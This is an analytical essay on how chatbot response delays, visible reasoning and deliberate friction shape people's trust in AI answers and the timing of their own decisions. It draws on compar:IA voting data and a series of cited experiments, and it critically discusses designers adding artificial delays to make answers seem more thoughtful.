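The largest test of these effects was partly accidental. The French government runs compar:IA, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money. When a visitor asked a question that a model had already answered, the site chose at random whether to show a stored answer or a fresh one.

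The developers wanted stored answers to appear gradually, like fresh ones, but a software bug shortened the pauses. A typical stored answer took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh one.

Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received votes both when visitors watched them being written and when they appeared at once. Excluding ties, the texts won 57% of their votes in the first case and 29% in the second. Voters were also 12 percentage points more likely to call the instant version superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

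The instant answer usually appeared beside one that was still being written, and this contrast probably made it look worse. But instant answers also did worse without the contrast. When both answers in a pair were written while the user waited, each got a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. The rate was 1.4 percentage points lower when both were instant, and 3 points lower for an instant answer beside a slower one.

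Visitors may have thought less work went into an instant answer. They may also have read it less carefully, since people can follow text as it appears but tend to skim a finished block. Chen and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. They cite a 2025 experiment on AI writing tools in which people gave the highest quality ratings to text that appeared slightly faster than average reading speed. People also found that pace the most comfortable, which suggests that reading explains at least part of the effect.

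Any benefit from watching an answer appear did not seem to grow when people watched for longer. Busy servers sometimes slowed the site's answers for reasons unrelated to their content. Across 324,029 conversations, slower answers did not win detectably more votes, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points from doubling the wait. But visitors were less likely to ask a second question after a slow first exchange. Each doubling of the wait lowered that chance by 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 22%. In a separate set of 4.4 million ChatGPT replies, people were also less likely to continue after a delay caused by busy servers.

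This doesn't contradict the result for thoughtfulness. On compar:IA, neither answer appears until both models have started, so a late start can't make one look more thoughtful than the other. The votes mostly test the effect of the pace after the first word, which Tan and colleagues kept constant. People could think better of an answer because of a short pause before it and because they can watch it appear, but not because the text appears slowly.

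The two studies differ on whether delays change behavior, but the laboratory participants had tasks to finish for money, while visitors to compar:IA could leave, so the website is better evidence of impatience. It also shows why a company could misjudge the effect of waiting if it looked only at votes. A delay that affects both answers equally can't change which answer wins, but it can still make visitors leave.

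### Why slow answers sometimes seem worse

Before chatbots became common, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, reported nearly the opposite result. Across seven experiments, the 1,928 participants generally judged an algorithm's slow predictions to be less accurate than its fast ones, but they trusted a person's slow predictions more than the fast ones.

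In the last experiment, 200 people saw 12 football predictions, each with the time the algorithm had supposedly taken to make it. Fast predictions took about 1 to 3 seconds and slow ones about 11 to 13. Participants then picked three predictions and earned five pence for each that came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their picks. All 12 were already on the screen, so picking a fast one saved no time. People picked fast predictions because they thought these were more likely to be right.

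Efendić and colleagues explain this by how hard people expect a task to be. In an experiment with 486 people, 79% of those asked about an algorithm thought predicting sales was easy for it, while 81% of those asked about a person thought it was hard. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but they gave only the person credit for it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the accuracy of a person's slow predictions at 4.85 and fast ones at 3.34. They rated the algorithm's slow predictions at 4.69 and fast ones at 4.91, a small penalty for slowness.

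The researchers then varied the difficulty directly, in two experiments with 100 people each. They described a prediction as easy if nine or ten pieces of information were available and as very difficult if only one or two were. People thought slow predictions were more accurate than fast ones when the prediction was difficult. When it was easy, they thought slow predictions were less accurate in one experiment and no different in the other. The pattern was similar whether a person or an algorithm made the prediction, although only about 50 people in each experiment judged an algorithm.

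How hard people expect a question to be would explain much of the conflict with the chatbot results. Advising a friend on a career change seems to need some thought, so a pause before the answer looks appropriate, whereas a pause before a simple calculation looks like a fault.

*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 54 people spoke with nine characters in virtual reality, mostly about errands such as returning a shirt or checking into a hotel. The characters replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. With longer delays, people rated the characters as less competent and were less willing to talk to them again. Of the 54 participants, 33 named a character with the longest delay as their least favorite.

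Few people would expect a shop clerk to think for six seconds about a returned shirt. But a silence of more than four seconds is awkward in speech whatever the task, so this experiment can't show that difficulty was the reason. Some characters filled the silence with a thinking gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see...", which made the response seem quicker but did not reliably make the character seem more competent.

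*The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion* (Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues, 2023) fits the expected-difficulty explanation less well. In this incentivized study, 116 students received advice from an AI system. Longer response times were associated with less aversion to the algorithm's advice, both in tasks that called for quick thinking and in those that called for slow thinking. If expected difficulty were the whole explanation, the advantage of slower responses should have shrunk or reversed in the quick tasks. However, a task that is quick for a student may seem hard for a machine, as image recognition did for years.

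Tan and colleagues found that delay had a similar effect on how thoughtful people judged answers to be in creation and advice tasks. Neither kind of task was obviously easy, so this is little evidence about whether the effect depends on difficulty.

The way people learn about the delay could also matter. Most participants in the 2020 experiments didn't wait for the predictions but read that they had come "immediately" or "after a long pause". A written note draws attention to a delay that many chatbot users don't notice. But seeing fast and slow predictions side by side can't be the whole reason for the penalty. In one experiment, 236 people saw either only fast predictions or only slow ones, and those who saw slow ones still gave lower ratings. The gap grew from 0.44 points on the first prediction to 0.78 on the twelfth.

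So people who think better of a slow chatbot after a handful of requests might no longer do so after months of use. Previous experience with chatbots also seems to matter. Chen and colleagues mention a 2022 laboratory experiment by Ulrich Gnewuch and others, in which a delayed chatbot reply had opposing effects, and novices reacted differently from people who had used chatbots before. In a review of earlier work on text chatbots, Maslych and colleagues note that users preferred a short delay to a long one or none, because it seemed more realistic. People who now get instant answers every day may no longer find a pause realistic.

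Expected difficulty is still the best single explanation because it is the only one researchers have tested by changing it directly. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would have the same people ask a current chatbot an easy factual question and a hard planning question, with several different delays before the answers. Beforehand, they would say how hard they expected each question to be for the model.

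### Whether visible reasoning helps people spot mistakes

Rating an answer more highly would do no harm if people did so only when the answer was better. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether visible reasoning helps people tell good answers from bad ones. High school graduates looked at eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, each with an AI answer. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

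The study had five groups of 25 people. The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. These rates are calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
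| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that visible reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points. It raised acceptance of wrong answers by 2 points, which is too small a change to mean much with groups of this size. The reasoning seems to have helped people somewhat, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

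The summary, which is closest to what ChatGPT shows its users, made little difference. The group that saw arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers. Participants read these displays alongside the answer, not during a wait, so the experiment tested only the content of the display. But if a chatbot shows text for 20 seconds, reasons to doubt the answer would be more useful than a statement of good intentions.

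### Slowing answers down on purpose

If a pause makes an answer seem more thoughtful, a company could add one. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing assistants and research tools might deliberately delay replies, and use the pause to ask what the user expects the answer to include. A delay meant to improve users' opinion of the answer is harder to justify than one meant to make them reflect.

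Efendić argues in *A system's response time and its psychological consequences* that managers could adjust an algorithm's response time to increase trust in it, because algorithms often predict better than people and staff who distrust them make worse decisions. Efendić's experiments imply that the algorithm should seem fast when the prediction is simple, so adding a delay would backfire. The argument for slowing down applies only where users expect the task to be hard.

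Using a delay to build trust assumes that the system is accurate. A fixed delay is the same for good and bad answers, and a company can't remove it from the bad ones without knowing in advance which they are. If the goal is for staff to trust an accurate system, managers could show them its record of past predictions, from which staff could also learn when not to trust it.

The main objection to artificial delay is that it deceives people. Tan and colleagues discuss "performative deliberation", in which a pause imitates mental effort and leads users to think the system reasoned more than it did. Users can't easily check how long a model really worked. Novices may be more easily misled than experts, and in fields such as healthcare even a short artificial wait could be dangerous.

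Some designers defend "benevolent deception", which means misleading users for their own good. Tan and colleagues say that whether this is acceptable depends partly on whether a truthful alternative exists. A chatbot usually has one, since it can display how long the model worked. If it told users that it had held an answer for seven seconds to make it seem more thoughtful, the delay would presumably no longer improve their opinion of the answer, because that effect depends on users not knowing why they waited.

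Adding seven seconds to each answer would also make users of a service that sends 100 million answers a day wait about 194,000 more hours daily. Evidence from compar:IA suggests that some of them would ask fewer questions too. OpenAI has mostly shortened ChatGPT's waits, so it evidently does not think a reputation for thoughtfulness is worth much extra delay.

Some artificial pacing does not deceive people in this way. The developers of compar:IA also meant to slow text down by releasing stored answers piece by piece. If that had worked, the votes would probably have been fairer, because the same text would not have lost so many votes just for appearing all at once. The site could have told visitors about the pacing. If people prefer gradual text because it is easier to read, the pacing would have worked just as well even if they knew about it.

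## How waiting for an answer differs from waiting to decide

Every delay discussed so far ends when the answer arrives, but a delay in deciding often starts at that point, because someone who has read a chatbot's advice still has to act on it.

### Four cases

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to buy a used car they saw that morning. The chatbot may take two seconds or 20 minutes to answer, and it may recommend buying today or waiting a week to decide. The table shows when the person decides in each case if they follow the advice without further delay.

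| Answer arrives after | Advice | Person decides after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Buy now | 2 seconds |
| 2 seconds | Wait a week | 7 days |
| 20 minutes | Buy now | 20 minutes |
| 20 minutes | Wait a week | 7 days and 20 minutes |

Twenty minutes is about 0.2% of a week, so in the last case nearly all of the delay comes from the advice to wait. A much faster model would bring that decision forward by at most twenty minutes.

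Either delay can change without the other, but in practice they could still increase together. A reasoning model may identify more of what the buyer doesn't know, such as whether the car has a service record, and so recommend waiting more often. OpenAI or Anthropic could check this by sending the same questions to one model at low and high reasoning effort and counting how often it recommends waiting.

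People also don't always follow advice. A buyer advised to wait a week may buy that afternoon or take a month. To measure decision delay, a researcher has to find out when the person acted, which chat records often don't show.

### When a report holds up a purchase

The two delays overlap when someone puts off a decision until the answer arrives. Suppose someone about to buy a laptop requests a deep research report and holds off buying until it arrives 20 minutes later. Those 20 minutes are both model latency and decision delay.

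Someone who waits for an AI's report before buying a laptop may be waiting for information or taking time to decide. The difference would show if the report took only ten seconds. A buyer who would then purchase the laptop immediately was only waiting for information, and a faster model would remove the delay. A buyer who would still think it over until the evening is choosing to wait, and a faster model would do little to change that.

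Ordinary use of a slow mode comes closest to showing a taste for slower decisions when a buyer holds off on a purchase until the report arrives, since the buyer could have gone ahead without it. But the buyer chose the delay, knew roughly when it would end, and expected an answer when it did. Many people who order a report also weren't planning to buy anything in the next 20 minutes, so waiting for it doesn't delay their purchase.

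### Control, cost and ending

| | Waiting for an answer | Waiting to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Mostly the company, though the user can often pick a faster mode or stop the run | The user, within deadlines that other people set |
| What it costs | Attention, and sometimes money or allowance | Time without the thing chosen, worry, and the risk of losing the option |
| When it ends | When the answer is complete | When the user acts, which may be never |
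| Does the user get what they asked for? | Usually, but later | Not if they asked which option to take |

Waiting for an answer while a model works in the background takes a few minutes of the user's attention, however long the model runs. Putting off a decision on an apartment may take no attention but still cost thousands of dollars if somebody else rents it.

The last row probably matters most for demand. Someone who asks which of two apartments to rent and gets a good answer after 20 minutes has what they wanted. If the advice is to wait a week, they still don't know which apartment to take. The advice may be right, but they have to accept that they asked the wrong question or asked it too early.

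### When it pays to postpone a decision

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the standard view in economics that delay can be valuable when someone is uncertain, can't undo the decision, and can learn something by waiting. Its example is a forest that a country could clear for farming. The country can't get the original forest back after clearing it, but if it keeps the forest for now, it can still clear it later.

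In the chapter's invented figures, clearing the forest later is worth 140 whatever the country learns. Preserving it is worth 320 if it turns out to be very valuable and 60 if it turns out to be less valuable, and the two outcomes are assumed to be equally likely. A country that commits to preserving the forest forever can expect 190, the average of 320 and 60. One that waits to find out and then picks the better option can expect 230, the average of 320 and 140. The extra 40 comes entirely from the case in which the forest turns out to be less valuable and the country clears it instead of preserving it.

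Waiting would not help the country if nothing it could learn would change its plan. O'Reilly's *How Much Is It Worth to Know?*, an introduction to decision analysis for managers, makes the more general point that information has no value to someone who has already made up their mind.

For a personal decision, a simple version of the test is:

**value of postponing = chance that new information changes the choice × gain from changing − cost of the delay − chance of losing the option × loss**

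Suppose a person is inclined to accept a job offer but is considering waiting two days to answer. They expect to talk to two future colleagues in that time, and think there is a 20% chance of learning something that changes their mind. If that happens, they will be $10,000 better off than if they had accepted. Starting work two days later would cost them $400 in pay. There is also a 5% chance that the employer withdraws the offer, which would leave them $15,000 worse off on average.

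0.2 × $10,000 − $400 − 0.05 × $15,000 = $850

Postponing is worthwhile. But if the gain from changing their mind were only $5,000, the result would be −$150, and a chatbot that told them to take two days would be giving bad advice. The break-even gain is $5,750. Other changes to the figures matter as much:

| Change to the original example | Value of postponing |
|---|---|
| None | $850 |
| The gain from changing is $5,000 | −$150 |
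| The chance of a changed mind is 10% | −$150 |
| The chance of losing the offer is 15% | −$650 |
| The employer promises to hold the offer | $1,600 |

The last row suggests that "ask the employer for two more days" is better advice than "wait two days". If the employer agrees, the person keeps the benefit of waiting and avoids most of the risk.

A chatbot can't do this calculation well without facts that only the user has, such as how eager the employer sounded. The test also gives little support to general advice to slow down. For example, someone buying a fully refundable coat can usually learn more by wearing it at home for an evening than by postponing the purchase.

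A slow answer can remove the reason for postponing. Suppose the job seeker orders a report and learns in 20 minutes much of what they had hoped to learn in two days. If the chance that two more days would change their mind falls from 20% to 8%, the value of postponing falls from $850 to −$350, so they should decide the same day. The job seeker waits longer for the model in order to decide sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if people who were patient with one delay were also patient with the other.

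### What a pause does to a choice

People may also gain new information by thinking about what they want. In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) tested whether a pause helps with that. They recruited 122 online workers, who had to complete tasks over two one-hour work periods. Workers who put tasks off until the second period usually had to do more in total.

Some workers chose as soon as they learned about the options, while others had to wait an hour after learning about them. The workers who chose at once put all the tasks in the first period in 46% of their choices, compared with 73% for those who waited. So the pause led people to choose less work overall.

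A third group waited an hour before hearing about the options, then chose at once. Their choices were about the same as those of people who hadn't waited. The hour helped only if people knew what they had to decide. In a laboratory version, Imas and colleagues also gave participants unrelated reasoning puzzles after the pause, and those who had waited did no better. The pause seems to have made people think about that particular choice rather than become more careful in general.

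The researchers then tried a one-day pause at a grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Customers received a coupon for a bag of flour, and each day they kept it added another bag, up to five. Of the customers who could use the coupon on the day they got it, 25% redeemed it at the first opportunity, compared with 9% of those who had to wait a day.

Slow AI answers may therefore have a benefit unrelated to the model. Someone who has typed in a question about a job offer knows what they have to decide, so they may think about it while they wait for the report. The online workers could do whatever they liked during their hour, and the wait still changed their choices, so the benefit might remain even if people do other things while the AI works. But no one in these experiments had a machine working on the question during the pause, and the pauses lasted an hour or a day,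 so the results give little reason to expect the same effect from a 20-second wait.

The experiments also can't show whether people want a pause, because Imas and colleagues imposed the wait. Someone may benefit from a delay they would have refused.

### The carry-over argument

A company might nevertheless look at the use of slow modes and expect a market for advice to slow down. The reasoning would go like this:

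1. People choose slow modes.
2. They choose them because they value deliberation.
3. They value it in their own deciding as well as in the machine's work.
4. So they will accept, or even pay for, advice to wait.

**People choose slow modes.** Much of the recorded use of slow modes came from routers, defaults and subscriptions that included other things, so it is easy to overestimate how many people chose them. Some clearly did, as OpenAI's decision to restore its Extended setting suggests. This step of the argument holds for those users, so the conclusion applies only to them.

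People may choose slower AI answers without valuing deliberation. They may just want a better answer, and would be happier still to get it at once, as customers who pay double for Fast evidently would. They may also want less work. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 836 people simple tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medalists, to do alone or with GPT-4o. The AI did not reliably save time overall, but people who used it reported less effort, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Less effort was therefore a benefit in itself, and a user who wants it may be glad to let a slow model take as long as it needs.

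A defender of the argument can fairly reply that most people put up with a slow model because slow work tends to be better, and that the same reason would apply to their own decisions. But then they should accept a decision delay only when it passes the test above, and many delays don't.

The weakest step is the assumption that people who value longer thinking from a model also value it in their own decisions. Users can do something else while a model thinks, but when they take longer to decide, they have to do the thinking themselves and live with an open question. A person could choose the slowest mode precisely to avoid that.

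Patience may not carry over even between more similar kinds of delay. Thompson-Davies's psychology thesis *Delay Discounting and the Cost of Waiting* (2021) compared two ways of getting a larger reward later in a video game. Players either had to stop playing until the points arrived or could keep playing in the meantime. Once the two kinds of trial came in separate blocks, players valued the delayed reward less when they had to stop. *Reduced access to reinforcement drives delay discounting during experienced delays* (Macaskill, Thompson-Davies and Hunt, 2023) found that this was mainly because people couldn't get other rewards while they waited.

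These two delays closely resemble attended and background waits. Yet in the thesis, patience with one did not consistently correlate with patience with the other. The measures may have been too noisy to detect a link. Still, if patience with a game doesn't predict patience with the same game under slightly different rules, patience with ChatGPT is a poor predictor of how someone will handle a job offer.

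Some evidence, though, suggests that people value the chance to decide later. The OECD chapter describes a 2008 survey by Corrigan and others about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The survey estimated how much compensation people would need to commit to the improvement immediately instead of taking another year to learn about its value. The amount was more than 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement. But only 158 people took part, and a year's delay in improving a lake may have seemed harmless to them.

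People may also like postponing a decision for reasons that have little to do with thinking it over. *The Impact of Consumers' Choice Deferral Behavior on Their Intertemporal Choice Preference* cites research in which putting off a decision reduced people's negative feelings when the choice involved painful trade-offs. Someone who dreads telling their boss that they are leaving may welcome advice to wait a week, then spend that week avoiding thinking about the decision.

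People who value their own deliberation might still not accept or pay for advice to wait, because they can postpone a decision without help and may already intend to. The advice is useful to them only if it changes what they do.

A chatbot could make its advice to wait specific by telling a job seeker to ask for an extension until Friday, call two future colleagues and decide that evening. People may well pay for a plan like that, but they would be paying for help with the decision, with the delay as only one part of it. To learn how many people want such advice, researchers have to offer it to them, because people's use of slow modes doesn't show whether they want to be told to decide later.

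The number of users also falls at each step. Suppose 20 of every 100 users choose a slow mode, 10 of them because they value deliberation, and 5 of those 10 value it in their own decisions too. Some of those five won't need advice to decide later.

The conclusion could still be true for some other reason. A slow answer might make advice to wait more convincing, or slow modes might attract people who like to take their time. But slow models might also make people deliberate less.

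### Whether visible effort makes advice more persuasive

People rated answers as more thoughtful after a nine-second pause, and they might also be more willing to follow advice that seems thoughtful. One participant in the experiment by Cox and colleagues wrote that the five seconds of displayed thinking "allowed me to gather my thoughts" and trust that the chatbot was taking the question seriously.

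*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports a larger experiment that measured what people did. The 752 participants acted as hiring managers and were paid for each correct decision. They first judged a candidate on their own, then saw an AI recommendation with no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning, and made a final decision. Those who saw no reasoning got a spinning symbol with the words "AI is thinking", so everyone knew that the AI could reason.

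In the first half of the experiment, participants and the AI both had ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the second half, participants also saw a rating of how well the candidate's personality fit the job. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
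| Agreed with the AI, participant knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing more | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Showing the AI's reasoning made people more likely to agree with it, including when they had important information that the AI lacked. The effect was small, at most 4.4 percentage points. People still made good use of their information, but not as much as they would have without seeing the reasoning.

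Extensive reasoning did not reliably increase agreement more than brief reasoning did. The text appeared at a fixed 20 words a second, so people who saw the extensive version also watched for longer. If a longer display of work made advice more persuasive, this group should have agreed more. People seem to respond to seeing some reasoning, but taking longer to show more of it seems to add little agreement.

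The job offer shows how this could do harm. A chatbot that assumes a 5% chance of losing the offer would calculate a benefit of $850 from waiting two days and recommend the delay. Suppose the user has heard that the employer has another strong candidate, and puts the chance at 15%. Waiting then costs them $650 on average, but a page of careful reasoning could persuade them to set aside what they know and wait anyway.

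The same display would presumably make "accept today" more persuasive too, so none of this gives advice to wait a special advantage. People might find advice to hurry odd when a model has taken 20 minutes to produce it, which would favor advice to wait, but that is a guess. An experiment could check it by randomly assigning people to the four cases in the first table and comparing how many follow the advice in each.

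Advice to wait is also hard to check in advance. Palod and colleagues asked people to judge AI answers to difficult problems, and found that arguments for and against an answer helped most when participants doubted they could solve the problem themselves. For someone who can't tell whether to postpone a decision, a chatbot could similarly set out what they might learn and what they might lose by waiting.

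*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) reviews other work on displayed reasoning. Highlighting parts of the reasoning, for example, can help people recognize correct answers but can also make incorrect ones more persuasive.

### Leaving the thinking to the machine

A user who has watched a model work for 20 minutes may feel that the question has had enough thought. The model's deliberation would then replace the user's, and slow modes would make people want less time to decide.

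In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call the extreme form of this "cognitive surrender", where people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where someone hands over a defined task, such as a sum, but keeps control of the reasoning. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) similarly distinguishes having an AI draft a message from taking one's beliefs from it. Asking a chatbot to list the terms of a job offer would be offloading, while concluding that now is the time to change jobs because the chatbot recommended it comes closer to surrender.

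In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two-thirds of them could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. People without the chatbot got 46% right. Those with it got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was wrong. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 80% of the time.

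That 80% overstates how much thinking people gave up. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones many people give without help, so some participants would have made the same mistake alone. The fall from 46% to 32% is better evidence, because the researchers chose at random when the chatbot would be wrong. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, by about 12 points out of 100, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

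People relied on the AI less when they had a reason to check. In another of the experiments, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the faulty answers, compared with 20% among people without payment or feedback. Personal decisions have high stakes but rarely bring such quick feedback. Someone who takes the wrong job may not find out for a year, and never learns how the other job would have gone.

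People also seem to learn less when they hand over the work. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they let the AI write the code. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students retained less mathematics with generative AI, and argues that calculators and search engines had not caused a similar decline because students still did the reasoning.

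Shaw and Nave used a fast model, so their experiments don't show whether a slow one makes surrender more or less likely. The wait gives users time to think, as the hour did for the online workers, but it may also make them feel they don't need to. The puzzles also had one right answer, and people may be less willing to let a chatbot decide what they want from a career.

Surrender could even increase the number of people who follow advice to wait. Someone who adopts whatever the chatbot recommends will wait a week if told to, but they may not think about the decision during that week because they have already left it to the chatbot. They would then gain only whatever new information reached them, such as a reply from another employer. A company that counted how many users followed the advice would record a success, even if those users had deliberated no more than they would have without the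 wait.

Some designs try to keep the user involved. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes a way for people to inspect and edit a model's reasoning about personal decisions, which often depend on the user's own values. Cox and colleagues summarize tests by Pang and others in which people using this kind of display felt more in control and more aware of the assumptions behind an answer. A user who corrects a model's assumption about how much they care about salary is doing part of the deliberating while they wait, but most users of deep research just read the report at the end.

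### Whether slow modes attract reflective people

Even if slow models don't change anyone's habits, people who use them might be more open to advice to wait because they already tended to think things over.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 slow-mode users are reflective, compared with 30 of 100 fast-mode users. Half of all reflective people and a fifth of everyone else would follow advice to postpone a decision, so 38 of the slow-mode users would follow it and 29 of the fast-mode users. The slow answers had no effect in this example, but a company might take the difference of nine as proof that they make people patient.

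The evidence doesn't clearly show that people who use AI are especially reflective. The Need for Cognition scale is a questionnaire that measures how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice scored slightly lower on it (3.36) than those who consulted the chatbot once or never (3.57). The statistical test seems to have counted each person several times, once per puzzle, so the difference is less certain than it looks. In the first experiment, people with higher scores also used the chatbot less.

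*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found no reliable link between this score and whether people used AI on a task. A favorable attitude to AI predicted use much better. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), students who were keener on technology reported slightly less reflection. If early users of slow modes are mainly enthusiasts who try every new feature, they may be no more reflective than anyone else.

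These studies compare people who use AI more with people who use it less, or look at differences among students who use it. They don't compare users of slow and fast modes, so those users could still differ in the way the argument requires. Yu and colleagues found that people who disliked thinking expected AI to save them more time. A model that takes 20 minutes might disappoint such people, leaving more reflective users in the slow mode, or they might prefer it because it does the most thinking for them.

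OpenAI could separate the effect of slow answers from the habits of the people who choose them by giving a random half of willing subscribers a higher default effort setting for a month. It could then offer both halves the same advice about a decision they were facing and ask later when they had acted. If both halves waited equally long, any difference between people who normally use slow modes and those who use fast ones would probably come from the people themselves.

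Such a difference would be of limited use to a company that wanted to sell advice to wait, because the people most willing to follow that advice would often have waited anyway. Someone who has already spent a week considering a job offer may need a reason to stop deliberating.

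## Whether people want advice that slows their decisions

A job seeker whose chatbot recommends taking two days to answer might like the advice and accept the offer that afternoon anyway. Another might resent it, wait, and end up with a better job. A third might be glad of it afterwards but would never have picked a chatbot that gives such advice. All three could be said to want it in some sense, so it helps to separate four outcomes:

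| Outcome | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Liking the advice | A good rating soon after receiving it |
| Following it | The date on which the person acts |
| Benefiting from it | A better result than similar people get without it |
| Choosing it beforehand | Picking or paying for it when a direct answer is also on offer |

A company that wants to sell advice to wait needs the last of these. Most of the relevant experiments measure the other three, and test obstacles that last seconds or minutes rather than advice to put something off for a week.

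### Making people stop and think

Friction is a deliberate step or pause that makes a user think before going on. Researchers usually add it to reduce over-reliance, which means following an AI's suggestion when it is wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people who looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions but missed the right ingredient a quarter of the time.

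Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and the reasons for it immediately. Three others added a step or a wait. In one, people had to click a button to see the suggestion. In another, they chose an ingredient on their own and could then change their minds. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen read "AI is processing the image".

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Designs with friction |
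|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Friction more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI did much better still on the same questions. Over all the questions, friction made no reliable difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with friction and 72% without it. Friction seems to have led people to reject some good suggestions along with the bad ones.

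This experiment's ratings only weakly support the claim it is often cited for, that users dislike the designs that help them most. On a five-point scale, participants rated their trust in the AI at 3.72 with friction and 3.91 without, and their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with friction and 3.78 without. Neither difference was statistically reliable. Participants did find the designs with friction more complex, but not more difficult.

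The main evidence for a trade-off is that people who did better when the AI was wrong also tended to trust it less and be less keen to use it again. These low ratings may reflect the AI's errors more than the friction, because someone who catches an AI making mistakes has good reason to think less of it.

Of the three kinds of friction, the 30-second wait is the most like a slow chatbot, because participants thought the machine was working. They could use the time to form their own view before the suggestion arrived. The three kinds did not differ reliably, though the groups may have been too small to reveal a difference.

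The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, friction raised the share of their answers that were fully correct, with both the right ingredient and the best replacement, from 2% to 11%. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking less, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. If advice to wait works the same way, it will most help people who already tend to think things over.

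Friction doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. Three kinds of friction failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

People can also misjudge which kind of friction helps them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing before they saw the draft. Some identified the assumptions behind the plan, some worked out what would happen if one step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task more demanding, but participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

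### Assistants that ask before they answer

A chatbot can also slow a decision by asking questions. Many now ask what the user wants before making a recommendation, and people seem to like it. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment, a car or a smart lock. Half first had to answer two questions about their preferences. In both groups, the assistant then appeared to work for about ten seconds before replying.

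Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, if the task required a lock to be installed within a week, the assistant might recommend one that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt that the assistant understood them (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
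| Accepted a sound recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions delayed the answer but made people quicker to accept it. The group that answered them also spent about 20 seconds less on the page where they gave their verdict, so the questions may not have lengthened the whole process. Participants were especially likely to miss a fault in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with such a fault, compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere.

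Some of this extra acceptance was reasonable. People who had stated their preferences got recommendations that fitted them, and they asked for fewer changes as a matter of taste. Two-thirds of the recommendations in the experiment were faulty, which is presumably far more than in ordinary use. If only 10 in 100 were faulty, the questions would lead people to accept about one more faulty recommendation and 13 or 14 more sound ones. Participants also didn't have to live in the apartment they chose, and they might have checked more carefully if they did. But 143 of the 180 had said that they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they use AI, so people's own accounts of how carefully they decide are unreliable.

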